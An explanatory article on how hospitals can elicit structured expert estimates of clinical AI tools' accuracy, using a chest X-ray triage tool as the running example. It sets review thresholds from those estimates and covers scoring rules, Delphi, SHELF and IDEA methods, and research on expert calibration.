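# Eliciting expert judgements of reliance on clinical AI tools and setting review thresholds from them

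## Reliance on AI tools, and what a review threshold decides

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, draft clinical notes and predict which patients will get worse. A clinician checks some of what these tools produce before anyone acts on it, and the rest may be used unchecked. A review threshold is the probability of being correct below which an output goes to a reviewer, who may be a clinician or another expert. To set one, a hospital needs to know how often the tool errs and how much its errors matter. A hospital that has just installed a tool rarely has good data on either, so it asks experts. Elicitation means asking them in a structured way, with defined questions and numerical answers that someone can later compare with what happened.

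Chest X-rays make a convenient example. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, evaluated a tool called qXR at Frimley Health, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in England. The tool gives every film a score between 0 and 1, described as the probability that the film is abnormal, and at the manufacturer's preset cut-off of 0.5 it sorts films into abnormal and normal. During the pilot it ran in the background without affecting anyone's care. Two radiologists, blind to its output, then agreed on whether each of 522 films was normal, in the sense of needing no further imaging or follow-up. (Five of the seven authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the tool.)

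| | Film abnormal | Film normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: abnormal | 62 | 112 | 174 |
| Tool: normal | 2 | 346 | 348 |
| Total | 64 | 458 | 522 |

Now suppose the department has too few radiologists to read all 522 X-rays, which is realistic. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and the number of X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report at about 330,000. In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, one radiologist says that reviewing an AI-drafted X-ray report takes him about 45 seconds, whereas writing one took at least 75. At that rate, reviewing all 522 would take six and a half hours, and reviewing only the 174 that the tool flags would take a little over two. The obvious policy is to read those 174 and accept the tool's verdict on the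 other 348.

Frimley could not do this today, because UK regulations require a human to sign off every report, as Nash and colleagues explain. But a company called Oxipit has software that reports normal chest films on its own, and that software already has the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union.

### What the counts measure

Accuracy is the share of all films that the tool classifies correctly, which is 78% ((62 + 346) / 522). It is a poor guide here because a program that called every film normal would score 88% (458 / 522) but miss every sick patient.

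Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the tool flags, 62 of 64, or 97%. Specificity is the share of normal films that it passes, 346 of 458, or 76%. The department, however, needs to know how likely a film is to be normal once the tool has classed it as normal. This is the negative predictive value, 346 of 348, or 99.4%. The positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged film is abnormal, is only 36%, so nearly two flags in three are false alarms.

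Predictive values depend on the base rate, which is how common abnormal films are among a department's patients. At Frimley the base rate was 12% among patients referred by general practitioners and outpatient clinics. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the negative predictive value for other mixes of patients, holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. It falls from 99.5% where 90% of films are normal to 89% where only 25% are, so that one "normal" result in nine is wrong instead of about one in two hundred. A Danish study that they cite, which included emergency patients and inpatients, was close to the second case, with about 28% normal films. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the base rate of disease in chest radiographs at 1% to 20%, referring mainly to preventive examinations. One hospital's predictive value therefore applies to another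 only if their patients have similar base rates.

High overall agreement can also hide missed errors in written output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an automated checker agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 AI-written notes. If only five of the notes are unsafe and the checker passes all five, its sensitivity to unsafe notes is zero despite the 90% agreement.

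### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on a tool's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the tool. A department that leaves the 348 films unread is therefore relying on the tool, whatever its radiologists think of it. Reliance and trust often go together, but people also rely on tools for reasons that have little to do with trust, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them. A radiologist with a backlog may think poorly of qXR and still leave the films it marks as normal unread, because patients would otherwise wait another month.

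*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did. It concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system when they should, which matters for anyone who plans to ask clinicians how much they trust a tool. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, so the review is better evidence about the concepts of trust and reliance than about doctors.

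Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. One of qXR's two misses was a lung nodule that later proved to be cancer. Sending that patient home because the tool reported the film as normal would be over-reliance. The other miss is a less clear example, since a follow-up CT scan found nothing wrong. A reviewer who opened one of the 62 correctly flagged films and dismissed the flag would be under-relying on the tool. Checking a correct output takes 45 seconds, but the check itself is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

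Both labels depend on hindsight, so neither is enough to show that a policy is wrong. Leaving 348 films unread produces over-reliance at least once in this sample, but it might still be the right policy if the radiologists used the four hours saved for patients who needed them more. Researchers have several ways of measuring reliance from decisions, most of which compare a person's answer before and after seeing the tool's. These methods measure reliance in single cases, whereas setting a review threshold means choosing for all the cases at once.

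### Two decisions called a threshold

One decision is whether a tool is accurate enough to use at all. A committee makes it once per tool, or once per version. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to adopt, made such a decision about software for detecting broken bones. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), allowed four tools into urgent care for two years while their makers gather evidence. It limited a fifth to research because NICE had found no study that compared clinicians' readings with and without it.

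The other decision, the review threshold proper, is which individual outputs need a reviewer, and a hospital applies it to every film. In breast screening, Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara is now allowed to let its software report the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads every other examination. European programmes currently have each mammogram read twice, and by Vara's count about 97% turn out normal, so the potential saving in radiologists' work is large. According to Vara, a monitoring system sets each site's operating point, the score at which the line falls, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if performance signals leave set limits. Constantin adds that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use.

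A tool can be good enough to help a reviewer but not to replace one, or good enough to replace one only on its most clear-cut films. NICE's committee judged the clinical risk of the fracture tools to be low because a healthcare professional still interprets every X-ray and a definitive radiology report still follows. That reasoning doesn't apply if the human readings are removed.

In the chest X-ray department, the manufacturer's cut-off of 0.5 becomes the review rule if nobody chooses another. Kumar and colleagues also tried 0.15. At that setting the tool would have missed none of the 64 abnormal films, but its specificity would have dropped to 52%, and 284 films would have gone to a reviewer instead of 174. The extra 110 films take about 80 minutes to review and include two abnormal films that the tool would miss at 0.5, one of them showing a cancer. Whether the extra review is worthwhile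 depends on how bad a missed cancer is, what else the radiologist would do with 80 minutes, and how likely the reviewer is to spot what the tool missed, none of which the tool's accuracy figures measure. Finding no misses among 64 films is also compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%, so it is weak evidence that the tool would miss nothing at 0.15.

The tool's score cannot be used directly as the probability that the threshold needs. If it could, a film with a score of 0.3 for abnormality would have a 70% chance of being normal. By subtraction from the published figures, 110 films scored between 0.15 and 0.5, and the radiologists judged two of them abnormal, which is under 2%. If the scores were probabilities, we would expect at least 16. Part of the gap may be a matter of definition, since qXR can pick up old rib fractures and small long-standing nodules that a radiologist would pass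 as normal. Either way, until local results exist, an expert has to estimate how likely the tool is to be right at a given score.

### Three things an expert may be asked

An expert can give a hospital a probability, a prediction of behaviour or a tolerance. People confuse the three because each may be expressed as a percentage.

To elicit the probability, one might ask the expert how many of 100 films that the tool calls normal really are normal. The answer is the expert's estimate of the tool's accuracy, and it can be right or wrong. At Frimley the true figure was about 99, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.9 to 99.9. The question needs precise wording, because an expert who is asked "how accurate is the tool?" might reasonably answer 78, the percentage of all films that it classifies correctly, while a colleague answers 99, counting only the films it calls normal. "Normal" needs defining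 too. Nash and colleagues point out that the term has no standard definition for chest X-rays, and that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal film.

For behaviour, the expert estimates how many of the AI tool's results on those 100 films they would accept without opening the image. This is a forecast of the expert's own conduct, so it could be checked against the department's computer logs.

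In answering a question about tolerance, an expert states how many wrong verdicts in the 100 would be acceptable. This is a value judgement, so no log or audit can show it to be false. Colleagues can still dispute it by pointing to the harm a missed cancer does to a patient or a longer queue does to everyone else.

The three differed widely at a hospital in Copenhagen. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the first day of a tool that diagnoses osteoarthritis on knee X-rays. The department had built it into an automated triage workflow with no immediate clinical supervision, though a human read all the films later. The tool misread the first patient's X-ray. The team then asked radiology staff what error rate was acceptable for such a tool, and the average answer was 6.8%. The same tool had an error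 rate of 13% in an earlier validation study.

The tool gets about 13 readings in 100 wrong, so 6.8% is too low as an estimate of its error rate. As a forecast of behaviour, 6.8% would imply that the department would keep the tool away from patients, but the department was already using it to direct them. Equally, a measured error rate of 13% does not mean that staff ought to accept 13%. Human readers disagree with experts on 10% to 14% of knee films, which is a reason to be more forgiving of the tool, but the staff would have to find that reason persuasive.

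### Why hospitals ask at all

Measured outcomes would be better than opinions about accuracy, but they are hard to get in time. Frimley's evaluation contains only 64 abnormal films, so the sensitivity it estimates could be anywhere from 89% to 99.6%. NICE found 16 studies of fracture tools, none in UK urgent care, and relied on clinical experts where evidence was missing. For example, the experts told the committee that unaided readers in the studies did worse than they would expect in practice, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

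A tool's accuracy at one site is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) describes a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that scored 0.63 on outside data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was far below the advertised figure. The same paper cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, of which 61% evaluate accuracy on local data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) also finds that local evaluation is limited. A hospital that has evaluated a tool locally must still recheck it, because a new scanner or a shift in local disease can change the tool's performance, as *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) notes. When no radiologist reads a film, the tool's mistakes on it go unrecorded unless somebody reviews the film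 later.

The volume of AI-written text makes it hard to check. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. At the radiologist's 45 seconds each, which is surely optimistic for a clinical note, checking them all would take 12,500 hours a week, or more than 300 people working full time. There is also no single correct note to compare a draft with, so clinicians must decide what counts as correct as well as check the draft, and their judgements can differ. In an audit of 124 urology consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgements it was compared with.

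## How to ask experts how often a tool is right

A question such as "How reliable is the chest X-ray tool?" leaves each radiologist to guess which films and patients it covers and what counts as correct. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise organisers to specify the time, place, method of investigation and units in the question itself. They wrote the guide for conservation scientists, who often lack counts and have to rely on estimates.

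Suppose a hospital wants to use the Frimley tool on emergency patients, who are more often ill than the patients in Frimley's evaluation. A usable question would be:

> Consider the next 1,000 chest X-rays of adult emergency patients at this hospital, starting on 1 January, that the current version of the tool scores below 0.5. Two consultant radiologists read each film without seeing the score, and a third settles any disagreement. On how many of the 1,000 will they find nothing that needs further imaging or follow-up?

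The score limit defines which outputs are included, the patient group determines the base rate, and the reading procedure defines "normal". The question also passes a good test for questions of this kind, because someone could carry out that audit and count the answer. To set a review threshold, the organisers might ask separately about scores below 0.15 and scores from 0.15 to 0.5.

They could also have asked for a probability: "What is the probability that a film the tool calls normal really is normal?" Hemming and colleagues prefer frequencies because people misread them less often. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, explains that a frequency question can also reveal more about an expert's uncertainty. A single film is either normal or not, so one number expresses all of an expert's uncertainty about it. The count out of 1,000 could take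 many values, and an expert may think some much more likely than others. Two radiologists could both give a probability of 95% for a single film when one is nearly sure that the count will be close to 950 and the other would not be surprised by 850. The hospital would want to know about this difference, which the probability question cannot reveal.

### Asking for a range

One way to elicit this uncertainty is to ask for quartiles. The expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible counts, then the median, which the true count is equally likely to fall above or below. The expert then gives the lower quartile, which divides the range below the median into two equally likely parts, and the upper quartile, which does the same above it. If our expert gives a median of 955 and quartiles of 935 and 970, they think there is a one in four chance that the count is below 935 and an even chance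 that it is between 935 and 970.

It is better to ask for these numbers one at a time. People who must give a whole interval at once tend to focus on a few possibilities that come easily to mind, according to guidance that Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022) review in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*.

The other common method uses chips and bins. The organiser divides the range into bins and hands the expert 20 chips, each worth a 5% chance, to distribute among them. The same expert might produce this:

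| Normal films out of 1,000 | 880–900 | 900–920 | 920–940 | 940–960 | 960–980 | 980–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Chips suit people who dislike stating probabilities, since they can see the shape of their opinion and adjust it by moving the chips. Little evidence shows which method gives more accurate answers. Bojke and colleagues found that recommendations on almost every choice in designing an elicitation lack empirical support.

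An analyst then fits a smooth curve to the answers. For a proportion, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density at a proportion x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). The two numbers a and b set its shape. Its mean is a/(a+b), and the curve gets narrower as a+b grows. With each chip at the middle of its bin, the chips have a mean m of 0.95 and a variance v of 0.00076, which is enough to find a and b:

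a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 0.0475/0.00076 − 1 = 61.5

a = 0.95 × 61.5 = 58.4, and b = 61.5 − 58.4 = 3.1

There is no such shortcut with quartiles, so a computer searches for the curve whose quartiles are closest to the expert's. A Beta distribution with a = 57 and b = 3 has quartiles of 93.5%, 95.5% and 97.1%, almost exactly what the expert said. Either way, the expert is roughly as sure as someone who had checked 60 films and found 57 normal.

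The curve fitted to the quartiles also implies a 6% chance that fewer than 900 of the 1,000 films are normal. The expert never said this, so the analyst should read this figure back and ask whether it sounds right. Other curves could fit the same three quartiles but give a different chance of a very bad result, and very bad results matter most when a tool might send sick patients home.

### Scoring an expert's answer

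Experts may have reasons to misstate how often a tool is right. A radiologist who persuaded the hospital to buy the tool may be inclined to overstate its accuracy, and a colleague who fears being replaced by it may be inclined to understate it. A proper scoring rule sets people's pay so that they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

The oldest is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays 1 minus the squared error. Suppose an expert believes that a film is normal with probability p but reports q. The hospital later looks up the radiologists' verdict. If the film was normal, the error is 1 − q and the expert scores 1 − (1 − q)². Otherwise the error is q and the score is 1 − q². The expert therefore expects

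p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when q = p and lowers the expected score for any other report, so honesty pays best. For an expert who believes 0.8, the figures are:

| Report | Score if normal | Score if abnormal | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

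The error has to be squared because otherwise experts would do better to exaggerate. If the score were 1 minus the plain error, the same expert would expect a score of 0.68 from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 from reporting 1.0. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) used quadratic scoring to pay medical students for their diagnostic probabilities.

However, experts lose little by misreporting slightly. An expert who believes the probability is 0.95 but reports 0.99 gives up 0.0016 of the stake, or 16p if a perfect score earns £100.

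A second weakness is that the proof assumes people care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk might report 0.5, which scores 0.75 whatever happens, even if their true estimate is 0.8, because reporting 0.8 could score as little as 0.36. Cautious people will therefore tend to give answers too close to 0.5. One reply, which Healy traces to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to keep the payments small, assuming that few people are cautious about pennies.

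Another solution is binarized scoring, which Hossain and Okui (2013) set out in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The expert can win a single fixed prize, and the score sets the chance of winning it. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the expert's squared error is smaller than that number. Because the expert either wins the prize or doesn't, attitudes to risk don't affect which answer is best, and anyone who wants the prize should want the best chance of winning it.

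People don't always report what they believe, even when doing so gives them the best odds of a reward. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, then asked them for that chance. All the students heard that an accurate answer would give them the best odds of winning $8. Some also saw exactly how each possible answer would change those odds, and 41.5% of their answers differed from the figure they had just been given, compared with 21.7% of the other students' answers. When the true chance was not 50%, the students who saw how the odds changed mostly erred towards 50%. Ordinary quadratic scoring showed a similar gap, 39.2% against 25.6%.

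Understating a belief can be tempting at the high probabilities typical of clinical tools. A person who believes 99% but reports 89% slightly lowers their overall chance of winning. But the false report raises their chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, and lowers it in the likely case only from 99.99% to 98.79%. When Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance, the rate of false reports fell to 32.5%, still well above the rate among students who saw no numbers.

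A re-analysis of the same data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirms the pull towards the middle. However, Healy reports that he and Kagel could not reproduce it with new participants. They had people answer alone and in pairs, and found hardly any signs of deliberate misreporting in the pairs' chat messages. On one easy question, 96.6% of individuals facing binarized scoring gave the right answer, compared with 92.1% of those who knew nothing about the payment formula. In preliminary results, people exaggerated little even under a linear rule that rewards exaggeration. Healy's slides have not been peer reviewed, and his design differed in several ways, including typed answers instead of a slider. Still, his results suggest that many people just answer the question, whatever the payment rule.

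Healy favours a list of choices. In each row, the expert chooses between winning a prize if the film is normal and having a stated chance, such as 90%, of winning the same prize. The organiser then picks one row at random and pays out according to the expert's choice. The row where the expert switches from one option to the other shows their probability, and they never have to combine several chances into one.

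The practical advice is much the same whoever is right about the students. Only 24.5% of reports were false when Danz and colleagues described the payment procedure briefly in words, and Healy would explain it in the instructions and leave it off the answer screen. A hospital that pays its experts could do the same, but it should be able to show the formula to anyone who asks, since clinicians may reasonably distrust a payment they cannot check.

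### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Most hospitals would consult several experts. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person may speak first and the others may adjust their answers to match. The Delphi, SHELF and IDEA methods guard against this by having the experts answer alone before they learn what anyone else thinks.

Experts in a Delphi exercise don't need to meet. Each sends an estimate to the organiser, who circulates the answers or a summary, without names and often with the reasons attached. The experts then revise their estimates privately, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The group estimate is usually the median or mean of the last round. Delphi is inexpensive and keeps senior colleagues from dominating, but if two radiologists have understood "normal" differently, they may never find out.

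The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) uses a workshop led by a trained facilitator. The experts review a dossier of the available evidence, and each privately gives quartiles or places chips. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group, which discusses why they differ. The group must then agree on a single distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the whole discussion, even if no member holds that view. The facilitator fits a curve to this judgement and tells the group what it implies, so that they can revise it. The result comes from negotiation, and a weak facilitator could let one forceful expert decide it.

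IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It combines private answers with open discussion, but doesn't require agreement:

1. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order so that the best guess does not anchor the other two. They then say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies in their range.
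2. The analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level of confidence and shows everyone's answers on a graph under code names.
3. The experts discuss the differences, by phone, by email or in person. The facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower and clears up differences in how people read the question.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
5. The analyst averages the lowest, highest and best values across experts.

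For the adjustment in step 2, suppose an expert's best guess is 955 and they are 70% sure the true value is between 920 and 980. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a 90% range of 910 to 987. Experts often ask why they must state a confidence level that the analyst will then change. Hemming and colleagues answer that people are less overconfident when they choose the level themselves.

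The discussion can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a section of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.50 or less, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) also reports that pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones. Both findings come from natural resource management, but the risk of misreading a question is surely as great in a hospital.

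In SHELF, experts see the evidence before they make their judgements. For IDEA, Hemming and colleagues would withhold background information until after the first round, because people anchor on numbers they have seen, even irrelevant ones. For an AI tool, the first number available is usually the manufacturer's accuracy figure. It seems wise to keep that figure out of the first round if the experts have enough experience of the tool or similar ones to give useful estimates without it.

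IDEA's averaging gives every expert equal weight. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know.

### When the experts are busy clinicians

A full exercise takes time, and few radiology departments with a backlog could spare their consultants for long. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an IDEA elicitation and another two to six weeks to run it. They advise against asking experts more than 15 to 20 questions in a day.

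Bojke and colleagues designed their reference methods with such limits in mind. They reviewed 16 sets of elicitation guidelines and found none written specifically for healthcare decisions. Their methods are for health technology assessment, in which bodies such as NICE judge whether a treatment or device is worth paying for. Using them to choose a hospital's review threshold goes beyond that purpose, and Bojke and colleagues expect other healthcare decisions to raise further considerations.

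Their first recommendation is to choose people who know the subject, even if they have no training in statistics. The questions must then do more of the work. Experts should estimate quantities that they might observe directly, and the organisers should break a complicated quantity into simpler ones. A radiologist may find it hard to say how often the tool's "normal" verdicts are right, but could more easily answer three separate questions:

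- Of 1,000 emergency films, how many are abnormal? (500)
- Of 100 abnormal films, how many will the tool flag? (97)
- Of 100 normal films, how many will it pass? (76)

The analyst then does the calculation. The tool would pass 380 normal films and 15 abnormal ones, so 380 of its 395 "normal" verdicts, or 96.2%, would be right. This is close to the expert's direct estimate of 955 in 1,000. If the two figures had been far apart, the analyst would have had good reason to ask the expert why.

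Bojke and colleagues also recommend collecting each clinician's own answers rather than relying solely on a consensus. This preserves disagreements that a hospital ought to know about. It also makes scheduling easier, since clinicians can fill in a short form between shifts and join a single call to discuss the results. However, when experts work remotely, some will reply late or lose interest. The guidelines agree on using five to ten experts, which a large department could find among its own staff. They also agree that organisers should pilot the questions and ask experts to give reasons for their answers. If a radiologist writes that the tool will perform poorly on films taken with the patient lying down, for example, the hospital can check whether it does.

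The advice to ask about observable quantities can be hard to follow for an AI tool. A radiologist who opens only the flagged films sees all the false alarms but none of the misses. They can answer from experience about the flagged films, but they would largely be guessing about the ones the tool passes, which are the films the hospital is thinking of leaving unread. The best people to ask are radiologists who read every film while the tool ran in the background, as at Frimley, and have since seen where its results differed from theirs.

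## How well calibrated expert estimates are, and how to combine them

Even a radiologist who has read every film alongside the tool may misjudge how often it is right. Calibration is how well the probabilities people state match what then happens. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research, defines a person as calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the statements they assign a probability of 80% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. People are overconfident if fewer turn out true than stated, and underconfident if more do.

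A calibrated expert can still be useless for choosing which outputs to check. If a tool gets 85% of its outputs right, an expert who gives every output an 85% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the outputs that are right. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect discrimination.

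### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score covers both qualities. It is the squared error from the quadratic scoring rule, averaged over many outputs, so a lower score is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

To calculate them, an analyst groups the outputs by the probability the expert gave. Group t contains n_t of the N outputs. The expert gave each output in the group probability r_t, and a share c_t of them were correct. The overall share of correct outputs is c.

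- uncertainty = c(1 − c)
- reliability = (1/N) Σ n_t (r_t − c_t)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ n_t (c_t − c)²

Uncertainty depends only on how often the tool was right, so the expert cannot change it. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when the expert's groups differ greatly in how often the tool was right.

Suppose an expert says 95% for each of 200 outputs, and 170 of them (85%) are right. Reliability is (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01. Resolution is zero because there is only one group. Uncertainty is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, which makes the Brier score 0.1375. Now suppose that 100 of the outputs came from clear films, of which the tool got 95 right, and 100 from poor films, of which it got 75 right. Three other experts might have judged the same outputs differently:

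| Expert's answers | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| 85% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 95% for clear films, 75% for poor ones | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1175 |
| 100% for clear films, 90% for poor ones | 0.0125 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

If the hospital reviews any output with less than an 80% chance of being right, it should review those for the poor films, which have a 75% chance. Only the expert who says 75% would send them to a reviewer. The hospital could also use the expert who says 100% and 90%, once it learned that this person's 90% means 75%. Correcting the estimates of someone who says 95% about everything doesn't help, because lowering them all to 85% still doesn't show which outputs to check.

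Real experts are often like the one in the last row. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* describes researchers who estimated the chance that their own trials would meet their main goal. Their AUC was 0.77, so they could distinguish to some extent between trials that would meet the goal and trials that wouldn't. But their Brier score was 0.25, the same as if they had said 50% every time.

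Measuring an expert's calibration takes many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when they should say 35%, and 80% when they should say 70%. On a 100-question test, that person had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated.

### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

A typical calibration experiment asks people to choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and to say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. When the questions are moderately difficult, people who say 90% are typically right only 75% of the time, according to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*. People do worse when they give ranges for unknown values. In the studies Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. An analyst who has fitted a curve to an expert's quartiles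 should therefore suspect that the curve understates the probability of very bad results.

People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In 16 experiments and sub-experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than accuracy did. The effect appeared again when separate groups took a hard test and an easy test, so it did not come merely from sorting the questions after people had answered them.

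The same effect might lead experts to overrate tools that are often wrong and underrate tools that are nearly always right. Experts are likely to underrate very good tools somewhat anyway, because an estimate for a tool that is right 99% of the time can be at most 1 percentage point too high but up to 99 points too low.

Knowing a subject may do little to improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on their own subject.

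Clinicians show much the same pattern when they judge their own diagnoses. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports that Meyer and colleagues found doctors' confidence exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin as cases became harder, although the researchers had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, the accuracy of 125 interns was 65% on easy cases and 40% on difficult ones, a drop of more than a third, but their confidence ratings fell by only about a seventh.

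In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, physiotherapists assessed three virtual patients. No more than 42% of them chose the same diagnosis for the difficult case, so at most 42% can have been right. Their average confidence was 63 out of 100.

### Weather forecasters, physicians and feedback

Weather forecasters are the well-known exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues report on rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points.

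Physicians did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981). They overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients they were treating at an outpatient clinic. Yet they recognised which symptoms were better predictors and appeared to use base rates correctly, so their trouble was mainly with calibration. Popular accounts of doctors' pneumonia estimates give slightly different figures. In The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, about 15% of patients had the disease when doctors said 90%, whereas Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* gives 20% at an average confidence of 88%.

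The usual explanation is feedback. Weather forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained, whatever they predicted, but physicians get much less feedback. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski's *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* describes physicians who relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. The physicians came to favour the signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed, even though these predicted it less well than the signs found across all pneumonia patients. A radiologist who opens only the films that an AI tool flags gets similarly selective feedback.

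Training experiments give this explanation some support. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an early one in which 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their calibration results after each session. Their average calibration error fell by 48% over five sessions, while the error of six people who didn't get this feedback rose by 36%. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran 11 sessions of 200 judgements each and found that almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

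The evidence from medicine is weaker. Feedback improved the interns' calibration on easy cases but not on difficult ones. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, residents diagnosed harder cases, and some were told the correct diagnosis each time. Those residents' calibration did not improve, and they became less confident in the diagnoses they had got right. People can also be well calibrated without training. In 1975, Fischhoff and Beyth reported that 150 Israeli students with no practice in stating probabilities had predicted the outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia with surprisingly good calibration.

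Physicians may also have a reason to overstate the chance of disease that is unrelated to feedback. In several of the older weather studies, forecasters put the chance of rain too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than getting wet, so a physician who says 90% may partly mean "we should treat this as pneumonia". The estimate then reflects the physician's tolerance for error as well as the probability of disease. A clearer question might correct this even if more feedback didn't.

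A hospital could reasonably give its experts one round of practice with feedback before asking them about a tool. The practice questions should be about the tool's outputs, not general knowledge, because the benefit of practice transfers poorly to other kinds of questions.

### Judging the tool instead of oneself

In most of this research, people estimate how likely their own answers are to be right. A radiologist could be well calibrated about their own readings and still misjudge the tool's readings, for example because the tool fails on films that look easy to a person.

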